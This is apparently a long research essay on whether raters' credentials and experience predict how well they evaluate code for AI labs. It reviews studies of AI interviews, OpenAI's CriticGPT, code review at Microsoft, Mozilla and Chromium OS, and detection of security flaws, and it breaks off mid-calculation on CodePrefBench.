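In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four roles completed the interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to recruiters who saw only the résumé and an automatic résumé score, or to recruiters who also saw the AI's report. The recruiters shortlisted 140 people. A hiring manager then interviewed them without knowing which group had chosen them. The pass rate was 29% for people chosen without the AI's report and 46% for people chosen with it.

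The second experiment tested the AI interview in an ordinary hiring process, with 34,493 applicants for one junior job. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group, and the pass rate was 34% in the group without the interview and 20 points higher in the group with it. This result is less certain, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, although the evidence looks stronger after adjusting for candidates' characteristics.

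The résumé's weakness was partly due to range restriction. People shortlisted from résumés alone had an average résumé score of 92 out of a possible 96.5, which left little room to distinguish one strong-looking candidate from another.

Aka and colleagues also analysed 4,372 earlier candidates and measured how often a model ranked someone who passed the final interview above someone who failed. Using conventional information such as résumé details, the model did so 62% of the time for junior candidates and 78% for more experienced ones. Adding the AI interview raised these figures to 79% and 86%. Credentials were therefore considerably more informative about people with a longer track record, whom labs pay the most.

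The final test in all of these experiments was another interview. The results show that an AI interview predicts success in a human one, but the researchers didn't measure performance on the job.

Three-quarters of the people invited to the interview never completed it. Their résumé scores were nearly the same as those of the people who did, which suggests that the interview did not drive away the strongest applicants in particular. But Aka and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Avery and others with roughly 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Requiring a recorded interview for an AI to assess cut the number who continued by about 53%, and the losses were largest among women and the most qualified applicants. Senior engineers with other offers may not want to spend 40 minutes on an AI interview to join a pool.

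### Skills that exist only on the résumé

The AI interviews also produced evidence on false credentials. The job in the second experiment required React, JavaScript and CSS, three common web technologies. About 21% of the people who completed the interview listed at least one of these on their résumé but couldn't answer a single question about it correctly, and 7.5% did so for all three. A check of 720 earlier candidates for a range of jobs gave almost the same overall figure, 21.6%.

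The researchers hired an independent senior developer to check a sample of 60 interviews. The developer agreed with 96% of the AI's skill judgements and was harsher on the rest. Some of these candidates may have been nervous or out of practice rather than dishonest. The problem was more common among younger and less experienced applicants, so the rate among senior raters is probably lower.

An identity check of the kind Mercor uses can confirm that a person is who they claim to be, but not that they know React. Gold tasks measure the skill of whoever is doing the work, so they can reveal both inflated skills and a skilled applicant who has handed the account to someone else.

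### Writing code and judging it

Most of this research measures how well people write code, whereas a contract rater mostly reads it.

Feigenspan, Kästner and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring Programming Experience*, tested something closer to the rater's job. They gave 128 students in Germany 40 minutes to work through up to ten pieces of Java, mostly by working out what each would print. The students' ratings of their own experience correlated at 0.54 with the number of right answers, although because of a technical fault only 70 students answered that question. The correlation was 0.36 for years of programming and almost exactly zero for years of professional programming. But few second-year students have worked as programmers, so the range is again restricted. Feigenspan and colleagues expected years and education to predict more among experienced programmers.

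In one task, the code put numbers into a list from largest to smallest, and only 22 of the 117 students who finished the task got it right. The researchers think many students assumed the usual order, smallest to largest, without checking. A rater who makes the same kind of assumption could approve faulty code.

*Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and their Link to Experience* (2022) describes a similar experiment, in which 37 people read up to 32 pieces of Java while researchers tracked their eye movements and brain activity. Common measures of experience again predicted speed and correctness poorly, and self-ratings predicted them better. The best readers went more directly to the relevant parts of the code, with less mental effort.

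Understanding code is only part of judging it. In these experiments, participants answered questions they were given, but a rater has to decide what to ask. Someone could correctly predict what the "/safedir" function does with every path they try and never think to try a symbolic link.

Danilova and others asked 44 freelancers to review code that stored passwords insecurely. Naiakshina and colleagues report that prompting people to think about security had similar effects on reviewers and on people who wrote password-storage code in earlier studies. Studies of people writing code are therefore a reasonable guide to how instructions affect reviewers as a group. The similarity doesn't show that the people who write the best code are also the best reviewers, which would require testing the same people on both tasks.

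A vendor that uses gold tasks could test its screening by comparing raters' credentials and entry scores with their later accuracy on those tasks. To avoid range restriction, it would also have to admit some applicants who didn't meet its entry requirements and measure their accuracy.

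## Do experienced raters catch subtle bugs?

OpenAI has published the closest thing to such a test. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues hid bugs in model-written Python and counted how many OpenAI's contractors found. The contractors came from ChatGPT's rating pool, reported a median of five years of Python experience and typically spent about fifty minutes on each review.

### How OpenAI hid the bugs and counted the catches

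A contractor began with a program ChatGPT had written and edited it to add a subtle bug. The contractor then described the bug in writing, as if they had just caught it in someone else's code. One example in the paper is a function that makes a list of *n* empty lists:

```python
# ChatGPT's version
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# After the contractor's edit
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
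```

Both versions print `[[], [], []]` when called to make three lists, so a reviewer who runs the function once and glances at the output will see nothing wrong. The difference appears only when a program changes one of the lists. In ChatGPT's version, adding "x" to the first list gives `[['x'], [], []]`. In the edited version, all three entries are the same list, so the result is `[['x'], ['x'], ['x']]`.

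The contractor then ran an AI critic on the edited code three times. If the critic found the bug every time, OpenAI asked for a trickier one, though it didn't strictly enforce this. McAleese and colleagues report that this made the bugs harder for both the critic and the research team to find.

Contractors and two models, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, then wrote critiques of edited programs. Graders from the same contractor pool judged whether each critique had found the inserted bug, without knowing who or what had written it. Nobody graded their own critique. The graders had a description of the bug, so they only had to recognise it, which takes far less skill than finding it.

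Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and graders preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. OpenAI also tested bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that an earlier rater had noticed. On these, graders preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. You would expect a smaller gap here, because these bugs were less severe and easier to spot.

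The comparison on inserted bugs wasn't obviously unfair to the contractors. OpenAI screened for bugs that were hard for an AI critic to catch, but not for bugs that were hard for people to catch. Training on thousands of similar bugs gave CriticGPT an advantage, but ChatGPT had no such training and still beat the contractors.

### Why the contractors missed bugs

McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' critiques and judged that most of the shortfall came from short reviews, missing domain knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs, in that order. They did not measure how much each factor contributed.

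Contractors working without AI help made fewer comments than the models, despite the fifty minutes. Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the bug. If each comment has a 20% chance of identifying the bug, a reviewer who makes one comment finds it 20% of the time, and a reviewer who makes four finds it 59% of the time, without being any better at judging code. In its usual setting, CriticGPT commented on an average of four places in each program.

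It isn't clear that better credentials would keep contractors from stopping after one or two comments. Some may stop because they have run out of ideas, and a stronger engineer might have more. But they may also stop because one serious problem seems like enough, or because the task pays the same however many comments they leave. A senior engineer on the same terms could easily stop at the same point for either of those reasons.

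Missing domain knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, is more directly related to expertise. Contractors rarely admitted to lacking it. They could decline any task but declined only 4%, typically because the task was broken or not in English. A lab that relies on raters to decline work they don't understand will therefore get many reviews from people who don't understand the code.

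Some of the inserted bugs were hard to find, and a smaller experiment in the same paper suggests how much difficulty affects human judgement. OpenAI collected pairs of solutions to competitive programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked contractors to pick the one that passed. They had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code. Guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy fell steeply from the easiest problems to the hardest, and an AI critique didn't help them significantly. The task is similar to rating a preference pair, except that OpenAI knew the right answer.

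If McAleese and colleagues ranked the causes correctly, the biggest cause of missed bugs is the one least obviously linked to credentials. A lab could test this cheaply by asking the same contractors to list every problem they can find and measuring how much of the gap closes. The contractors would also raise more false alarms.

### Contractors who start from an AI critique

OpenAI also had contractors write reviews on a form prefilled with CriticGPT's critique. They could keep, edit or delete its comments, or add their own. They often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them, but added new ones less often.

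On bugs that ChatGPT itself made, graders preferred critiques by contractors assisted by CriticGPT to unassisted ones about 60% of the time. The assisted critiques were also much more comprehensive, meaning they left out fewer serious problems. But contractors working alone wrote the fewest critiques with an invented bug or a nitpick, CriticGPT alone wrote many more, and assisted contractors were in between.

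On the inserted bugs, contractors assisted by CriticGPT were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. They mostly helped by removing comments that were wrong or trivial. Expertise is still useful for this, since someone who knows a library can quickly dismiss a false claim about it. But searching unfamiliar code for a bug is a different skill, and a vendor that tests for one won't necessarily find people who are good at the other. The contractors also didn't catch every false claim, and OpenAI acknowledges that they sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about a bug that CriticGPT had invented.

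OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training data that one rater had marked "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had found something serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

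The gap between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much the critique helped. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, whereas the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT flagged half of them, contractors using its critiques would have found serious problems in 12% of all "flawless" answers, which is twice the rate without a critique instead of four times. Some contractors may also have accepted a persuasive criticism that was wrong, and most of these answers weren't code. Still, the 6% suggests that a second person from the same pool tends to overlook what the first one overlooked.

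These experiments measure how well a pool with respectable credentials performs, but they don't show what experience contributes. McAleese and colleagues didn't compare contractors who had ten years of Python with contractors who had two, or the pool with people who wouldn't have qualified for it. Students might have caught half as many bugs, or just as many. McAleese and colleagues caution that some people could surely outperform the models, and that they tested the contractors OpenAI actually used, not the best it could have found. OpenAI did have a more experienced contractor check a random sample of the critique comparisons, which came to 14% of the median contractor's tasks.

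The model results are out of date. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", and OpenAI has since replaced it with reviewers that can search a whole codebase and run it. The measurements of the contractors are less dated, because nothing since 2024 has made people read code more carefully.

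### Years of experience and the share of problems found

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) includes the comparison that OpenAI's earlier experiment lacks. The researchers recruited 29 people, 28 of them professional developers, with 3 to 35 years of programming experience and a median of 10. They asked each person to review three small Java or Python programs, such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and a tic-tac-toe game, in which they had hidden between one and seven problems. One hidden bug converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

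The set-up resembles contract rating in that the reviewers hadn't seen the code before, could run it, and took a median of 37 minutes when they worked without help. Without help, they found a median of 50% of the hidden problems. When the researchers hadn't supplied the answers in advance, reviewers found every hidden problem in only 12 of 48 reviews.

Years of programming didn't predict who found the problems. In a statistical model that adjusts for the program, the type of problem and other factors, each additional year went with slightly lower odds of finding a given problem, a difference well within what chance could produce. The estimate implies that ten more years would change a reviewer's 50% chance of finding a problem to about 46%, with a plausible range of 35% to 57%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because a single reviewer supplied many of the data points. A modest benefit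 from experience remains possible, and Tufano and colleagues warn that their study may have been too small to detect one.

Years of experience did predict confidence. Reviewers rated their confidence in each review from 1 to 5, and those with ten more years of experience rated it about a quarter of a point higher. If a lab gives more weight to strong preferences, or lets raters argue over a disputed rating, it could give the most experienced raters extra influence when they are no more accurate than anyone else.

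The experiment provides limited evidence about subtle bugs for two reasons. Between two-thirds and four-fifths of the hidden problems made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated logic or a misleading comment, and only the rest made it do the wrong thing. The researchers also chose programs that any seasoned developer could understand. That was sensible for their purposes, but it meant reviewers didn't need the kind of specialist knowledge whose absence hurt OpenAI's contractors. The result is evidence against paying for general experience beyond the first few years, but it doesn't show whether a database engineer reviews database code better than a game developer does.

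Tufano and colleagues also tested AI assistance, with a less favourable result than OpenAI's. Developers who started from a ChatGPT review again found a median of 50% of the hidden problems. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of them on average, so the developers added little. They kept 89% of what ChatGPT had reported and concentrated on the lines it had flagged, while those who worked alone commented more widely across the code. The researchers recommend showing an automatic review only after the person has finished their own.

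Assistance may have helped OpenAI's contractors more because they wrote so little without it. The unassisted developers in this experiment, by contrast, reported an average of 7.7 problems per program. A reviewer who already searches thoroughly has less to gain from a list of places to look, and more to lose from being steered towards them.

Factors other than skill or assistance, such as the order of files, can affect whether a reviewer finds a bug. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which 106 people, 72 of them software developers, reviewed a change to several files, with the files ordered differently for two groups. According to a summary by Tufano and colleagues, reviewers were more likely to find a bug in a file that came early.

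### Experience with the code itself

Software companies keep records of who reviewed what, so researchers can study far more reviews than any experiment could collect. The reviewers in these records are employees and regular contributors who know the project's code, not contract raters. The records are therefore a poor guide to how well contract raters perform, but they are useful for studying which kind of experience matters.

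In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) analysed 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects (Azure, Bing, Visual Studio, Exchange and Office). They interviewed seven developers about what made a comment useful to the code's author, then used nearly a thousand hand-labelled comments to train a program that classified the rest. The most important factor in the program's classification was whether that author then changed the code within one line of the comment.

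About 65% of all comments were useful. The share depended heavily on whether the reviewer had dealt with the file before.

| Reviewer's experience | Useful comments without it | Useful comments with it |
|---|---|---|
| Has reviewed this file before | 32–37% | 65–71% |
| Has changed this file before | 60–67% | 63–74% |
| Has been at Microsoft for over a year | 60–62% | 66–70% |

The ranges cover the five projects, but the last row excludes Exchange, where usefulness showed no steady trend with time at the company. Having reviewed a file before mattered much more than a year at the company. Usefulness rose over roughly the first five reviews of a file and then levelled off at 70% to 80%. Reviewers who had changed a file once were as useful as those who had changed it ten times. Time at the company mattered most in the first nine months and hardly at all after the first year.

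These figures measure the share of comments that were useful, not the share of bugs that reviewers caught. The classifier counted suggestions about naming and spacing as useful, and Bird and Bacchelli had already found in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* that Microsoft's reviews were less about defects than people expected. The measure also ignores missed bugs, so a reviewer who makes one useful comment and misses four bugs scores 100%. If the figures did carry over to bug detection, a lab would do better to pay for five reviews' worth of practice with a codebase than for five more years of experience.

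Questions also distort the comparison. Developers who have never seen a file often have to ask what it does, and the classifier generally classified such questions as not useful because they don't improve the code. Some of the gap between newcomers and everyone else therefore exists because newcomers are still learning the code, rather than because they miss problems. Contract raters also need to learn the code, but in most projects they have nobody to ask.

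Bosu later looked for the same pattern elsewhere and didn't find it. In *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, Turzo and Bosu (2023) hand-labelled 2,500 review comments from Nova, one of the largest projects in the OpenDev open-source community. They scored each comment by how highly developers valued comments of that kind, with reports of functional defects scoring highest. The scores had no clear relationship with whether the reviewer had previously written or reviewed parts of the file.

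Reviewers who had contributed a lot of code to the project as a whole wrote more useful comments and raised fewer false alarms. Long membership had the opposite association, apparently because many people joined Nova years ago and have contributed very little since. The one hint that knowing the file helped was that reviewers who had written a larger share of it were more likely to point out a functional defect than to start a general discussion.

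The Nova result is weaker than it may seem, because all the factors in the model together explained only a tiny part of the variation between comments. It still casts doubt on measuring familiarity by file, and it gives vendors another reason to distrust years of experience as a measure. It doesn't contradict the broader idea that people review a project better after working on it.

### Bugs that got past reviewers at Mozilla

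*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) counted missed bugs, which neither of the studies above did. It examined 28,127 reviews from 2013 at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. When a developer later fixed a bug, the researchers traced the lines removed by the fix back to the change that had introduced them. If a reviewer had approved that change, they counted the review as having missed a bug.

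By this measure, 54% of reviews missed at least one bug, but that figure is probably too high. In a manual check, 9% of the changes the method identified as causing bugs had altered only comments, blank lines or formatting. The method also counts every later change as a bug fix, including new features, because Mozilla's records don't distinguish between them. These errors needn't invalidate comparisons between reviewers.

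Reviewers who had completed more reviews at Mozilla missed fewer bugs, and reviewers with more requests waiting missed more. Both relationships held across Mozilla and in each of its three largest parts. They were also small. Assuming that Kononenko and colleagues used natural logarithms, their estimates imply the following differences for Mozilla as a whole:

| Difference between two otherwise similar reviews | Change in the chance of a missed bug |
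|---|---|
| Reviewer has completed about ten times as many reviews | 3 percentage points lower |
| Reviewer has nine requests waiting instead of none | 4 points higher |
| Change is about ten times as long | 23 points higher |

In Firefox for Android, the smallest part, the same steps in experience and workload made a difference of about 9 and 10 points, respectively. Even there, clearing a reviewer's queue would have helped as much as finding a reviewer with ten times the experience. The length of the change mattered more than experience or workload. A lab could give its raters smaller pieces of code without hiring anyone.

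Mozilla may have given its most experienced reviewers the riskiest changes, in which case these figures understate the benefit of experience. Mozilla's "super reviews" offer some evidence of a larger benefit. Changes to core infrastructure needed a super review by one of 30 people chosen for their record as reviewers and their knowledge of the whole codebase. The chance of a missed bug was about 14 percentage points lower for these changes than for similar ones without a super review. Not all of that difference can be credited to expertise, because a super review is also an additional check, and people may take more care over a change that they know is important.

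Kononenko and colleagues also counted only experience gained at Mozilla, so an engineer who arrived after twenty years elsewhere would have started at zero. The researchers tried to separate reviews of one part of the codebase from reviews in general, but the two counts were so closely correlated that they had to drop the narrower one from the models for Mozilla as a whole and for its largest part. Their data can't show whether the better reviewers had more general reviewing skill or more knowledge of Mozilla. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) lists both as factors that other researchers have linked to fewer defects after release.

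Kononenko, Baysal and Godfrey surveyed 88 core Mozilla developers in *Code Review Quality* (2016). *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) reports that a survey of that group showed near-uniform agreement that a reviewer's experience affects quality. The records support the developers on the direction of the effect, but not necessarily on its size. Developers are probably thinking of particular colleagues who are very good, rather than the average difference between people with many reviews and people with few.

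Who reviews the code does seem to matter a great deal. In 1990s research on formal code inspections, Porter and others found that the choice of inspectors was among the strongest influences on the number of defects found. Later papers describe this finding differently. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) says the best predictor was the reviewers' level of expertise, whereas Bosu and colleagues refer to the "presence of certain reviewers". The second wording is more cautious, because someone can be unusually good at finding defects without having unusual credentials. Turzo and Bosu cite other research in which the best reviewer was up to ten times as efficient as the worst. With differences that large, a vendor has much to gain from measuring each rater's detection rate, even if years of experience and job titles predict it badly.

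### Can an outside rater know the code?

A rater who judges short, self-contained functions has no codebase to learn. The closest equivalent to knowing the codebase is knowing the library or type of problem involved. The vendor has to match raters to tasks on this basis, because OpenAI's contractors seldom declined work they weren't equipped for. The vendor could start by asking raters which libraries they know, but giving them a few gold tasks for each library would be better.

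Larger tasks give raters more opportunity to work in code they already know. The engineers on Project Marlin could pick a familiar repository, but they may not have done so. A fixed fee per task rewards choosing a repository where the work goes quickly, which may be one the engineer knows well or one that is small and simple.

A vendor could also recruit people who already maintain the open-source projects on its list. A project's public history shows who wrote which parts of it and how recently. This history is an unusually good credential because it is hard to fake, anyone can check it, and it shows the type of experience that helped reviewers on Nova.

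Where no such person is available, raters seem to become familiar with code fairly quickly, judging by the Microsoft figures. Suppose a vendor has ten engineers and ten repositories, with ten tasks in each. If every engineer does one task in each repository, all hundred reviews come from someone seeing the code for the first time, compared with only ten if every engineer stays with one repository. The lab pays for the same number of tasks and covers the same repositories either way.

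If the same engineer always rates a repository, that person's blind spots affect every rating for it. Two engineers could share two repositories to reduce this, but that would mean ten more first encounters. Familiarity may also make raters less careful. Turzo and Bosu found that comments became slightly less useful the more often the same two people had reviewed each other's work, possibly because each stopped checking what the other was good at. Nobody seems to have tested whether a rater who reads the same model's code every day starts trusting it in the same way, or learns its habitual mistakes and catches more of them.

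Experienced raters can miss a bug when recognizing it requires knowledge that isn't in the code. A function that charges a late fee after 30 days is wrong if the customer's contract allows 28, but a rater can't learn that from knowing Python. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that AI reviewers were also limited by missing knowledge. In small experiments with planted bugs, they caught between none and all of them, depending on how much unstated knowledge a bug required. Company employees pick up such rules from colleagues, but contract raters have to get them from the task description, so a lab that wants these bugs caught needs to include the rules there, however much it pays its raters.

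## Do experienced raters catch insecure code?

Customers will eventually report a bug that charges them a late fee two days early, but a security flaw can go unnoticed for years because it doesn't affect anyone who uses the program as intended. The code passes its tests and does what the request asked for, and the flaw matters only when somebody enters something that no honest user would type, as with the "/safedir" function. In BaxBench, a benchmark of AI-written server programs cited in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), roughly half of the programs that worked correctly were still exploitable, and a rater who checks only whether programs work would approve all of those.

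### Flaws with and without a familiar attack

In a 2021 experiment, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Each person received one of two versions at random, and each version had a different security flaw. Reduced to the essentials, the flawed lines looked like this:

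```java
// Version A: find an employee in the database
query = "SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '" + id + "'";

// Version B: work out the price of extra days off
cost = days * multiplier * 10;
```

Both lines use whatever the user types without checking it. In version A, someone can enter `' or '1'='1` as an ID. The query then matches employees whose ID is empty or for whom 1 equals 1, which is all of them. This attack, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks and even in jokes. In version B, someone can ask to buy −5 days off. If the multiplier is 3, five days cost 150, so −5 days cost −150 and the company pays the employee.

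Both flaws can be fixed in much the same way, by checking the input before using it. Yet 52 of the 80 people who reviewed version A found the flaw (65%), compared with 14 of the 66 who reviewed version B (21%). Those who caught the SQL injection mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. Those who caught the negative number, who had to work out the attack themselves, tended to say that they always check what users can enter.

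A vendor that tests raters on SQL injection will therefore learn who knows the famous example, but may learn little about who would catch an unfamiliar flaw. Ordinary bugs may be an even worse test. Braz and colleagues also inserted a bug unrelated to security. About half of the participants found it, and finding it had no clear relationship with finding the security flaw. The experiment could have missed a modest link, but a vendor shouldn't assume that raters who do well on gold tasks about correctness also do well on security.

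The participants were volunteers recruited through forums, social media and personal contacts, and the only reward was a $5 donation to charity. Most of them (105 of 146) had at least three years of professional experience. Contract raters have more reason to be careful, so their detection rates could be higher. The gap between the two versions is more likely to hold for contract raters, because participants were randomly assigned to a version.

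### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the remaining participants, 13 of 28 then found it in version A and 7 of 52 in version B. Nobody found the ordinary bug on the second look, so the extra time alone probably doesn't explain why more people found the vulnerability.

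Many of the people who missed the SQL injection evidently knew what it was but hadn't been looking for it. Most of those who missed the negative number couldn't find it even when they knew something was wrong, and eight of them mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

That design had no comparison group, so the researchers ran a second experiment with one. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. When saving a user failed, it wrote the whole database command to a log, including the user's personal details. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

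| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the leak into the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist matched to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

A request to focus on security raised detection by about 40 percentage points for each flaw. No difference in credentials had nearly as large an effect in any of the studies so far. The checklists had no reliable further effect, even though both contained items that pointed to the flaws.

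The participants' explanations suggest why. People who missed the leak without a security instruction most often said they were concentrating on something else, such as the code's structure. People who missed MD5 most often said they lacked the knowledge. An instruction can redirect a reviewer's attention, but a checklist item about password protection doesn't help someone who thinks MD5 is safe. One participant with a checklist considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice.

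Only one of the 33 people given no security instruction noticed the leak. That person worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. Knowing about that risk is useful for a rater, but the person's résumé would show a vendor only that they had worked at a bank.

Other researchers have also found that developers seldom think about security unprompted. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 practitioners, most of whom worked on software where security matters. When asked what they look for in a review, 9 mentioned security. When asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it, though some of them were probably embarrassed to say otherwise.

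Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, saw the same gap in behavior. They interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched them use an AI assistant on tasks where it mattered. Nobody's first prompt included a security requirement, even when the person had just explained the relevant danger in the interview. Neither years of experience nor having started before AI tools arrived reliably predicted how well the engineers handled security, although 15 people are too few to settle that.

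Rating projects differ in how much they prompt raters about security. HelpSteer3's raters had no security scale, so they were roughly in the position of the table's first row, while Project Marlin's instructions for the security fix did mention security. A lab can add a sentence about security to its instructions at no cost, but doing so may lead to more false alarms, which these detection rates don't measure. Raters looking for vulnerabilities may mark down safe code that merely looks suspicious, so a lab should test the new wording on gold tasks that include some safe programs.

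### What thirty hired reviewers can show

Those experiments used volunteers. In an earlier one, which was closer to contract rating, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting (in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser) and cross-site request forgery (in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend).

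No reviewer found all seven flaws. That alone doesn't show that they reviewed poorly, because a reviewer with an even chance of finding each flaw would find all seven less than 1% of the time. But *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a University of California, Berkeley dissertation that includes the experiment, describes the reviewers' effectiveness as low overall, with large differences between individuals. Neither experience nor education correlated with effectiveness. Braz and Bacchelli report that Edmundson and others concluded that manual review can be expensive and impractical because it takes several people to find a vulnerability.

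Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist. A vendor that ranked these 30 people by detection rate alone would partly reward indiscriminate reporting, so it needs to count false alarms too.

The finding about experience needs more caution, because 30 people can reveal only a fairly strong relationship. Researchers usually call a correlation significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. For *n* people, the smallest correlation that qualifies is

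$$r_{\min} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n - 2 + t^2}}$$

where *t* comes from a standard statistical table and is about 2.05 for 30 people. That gives 0.36. If two people differ in experience and the true correlation is 0.36, the more experienced one is the better reviewer about 62% of the time. A company might happily pay for that advantage, and this experiment could easily have missed it. With a true correlation of 0.3, a study of 30 people would reach significance only about a third of the time.

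A larger study of freelancers did find a link, though it measured how securely people write code, not how well they review it. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) paid 159 freelancers from Upwork to build part of a website in Python. Some could use Google's Gemini, and others could use no AI. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security, then gave each of the 138 working submissions one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided.

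Years of programming correlated with the score at 0.2. An experiment with 30 people would detect a correlation that small less than one time in five, so this result is consistent with the one from the 30 hired reviewers. Ten more years of programming was associated with a score only about 0.4 points higher, on a test where the average group scored around 2. About 95% of the submissions were open to cross-site request forgery, regardless of the programmers' overall experience.

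Freelancers who said they had some security experience did no better than those who said they had none. They averaged 1.95 points against 2.20, a difference that could be chance. "Security experience" covered anything from a single course to a degree in the subject. A vendor that asks applicants to tick a box for security experience would collect much the same information.

The two experiments by Braz and colleagues come closer to a rater's work, because the participants reviewed code. In both experiments, years of professional experience didn't reliably predict who found the flaws. But the statistical models controlled for habits that may come with experience, such as how often someone reviews code, so the results could understate the benefit of experience.

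Habits were somewhat better than years of experience at predicting who would find insecure code. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the flaw, as were people who said they actively consider vulnerabilities when they write code. In the 2022 experiment, people who said they consider vulnerabilities were also more likely to find the leak, but not the use of MD5. The link with frequent reviewing didn't reappear. A vendor can ask applicants about both habits, but applicants can inflate these answers as easily as self-ratings.

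### Security flaws that reviewers missed at Chromium OS

Experiments like these use one or two flaws, so their results could depend on which flaws were chosen. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied many more in the records of Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system on Google's Chromebooks. They collected 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect and 374 in which the reviewers approved code that contained one. The two groups contained very different kinds of defect.

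| Type of defect | Reviews in the sample | Share that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 100% |
| Failing to release a resource, such as memory | 75 | 95% |
| Two processes interfering with each other (a race condition) | 83 | 88% |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a memory buffer | 82 | 79% |
| Weak control over who may do what | 66 | 12% |
| Missing or faulty checks on input | 81 | 11% |
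| Using a resource after releasing it | 65 | 5% |

These percentages aren't detection rates, because the researchers gathered the catches and the misses separately. They found the catches by searching review comments for 105 words such as "race", "overflow" and "strcpy" (a dangerous function). That search would miss a comment like "check this value first". It may exaggerate the difference between types, but probably not enough to create a gap this wide.

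Paul and colleagues observe that reviewers tended to catch defects visible in a few lines of code and miss those that require running the program or following it through many files. Missing input checks were among the defects they overlooked most often, consistent with the holiday-price experiment. This implies that contract raters who see only one isolated function can find some flaws more easily but can't find others, since they can't tell whether another part of the program already checks the input.

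In the Chromium OS records, reviewers who had completed more reviews for the project were less likely to catch a security defect, the least favorable result for experience in any of these studies. Paul and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the reviewers are tired from constant reviewing, they have less time for each review, or finding security flaws is a separate skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. Chromium OS may also send its riskiest changes to its busiest reviewers, as Mozilla may have done. At Mozilla, though, experienced reviewers missed slightly fewer bugs of all kinds. If both results are right, experience on a project helps more with ordinary bugs than with security defects.

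By contrast, reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a security defect in it. The odds of catching a security defect were also about 4.5 times as high when the change was labelled as a bug fix. Reviewers learn nothing about security from such a label, so it may simply make them more suspicious, much as the instruction did in *Less is More*.

### How developers chose between secure and insecure code

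None of these studies asked anyone to compare two answers, as a rater does with a preference pair. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a study from Amazon's cloud division, did. The researchers built CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 pairs of programs. For 1,219 of the pairs, objective tests showed which program was better.

The 660 correctness pairs each contained a program that passed extensive tests and one that failed them. The 352 efficiency pairs each contained a faster and a slower solution, measured by how many instructions the processor carried out. For the 207 security pairs, the researchers took Python code in which a static analyser, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, had found a vulnerability. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o fix each vulnerability, then reran the analyser to confirm that the warning had gone.

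Eighteen software developers then judged the pairs. Two-thirds had computer science degrees, nearly all had more than two years of programming experience, and 43% rated their own Python skills as advanced. They would probably meet the requirements of several vendors' coding projects. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, averaging 6.8 minutes for correctness and about 9 for efficiency and security.

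The majority scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. Guessing would give 50%, so the security figure looks dreadful. But the developers could also call a pair a tie, and the researchers counted each tie as half a correct answer. For security, the developers called 73.9% of the pairs ties. The score is therefore

$$\text{score} = \text{share right} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{share tied}$$

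$$59.7\% = \text{share right} + 36.95\%$$

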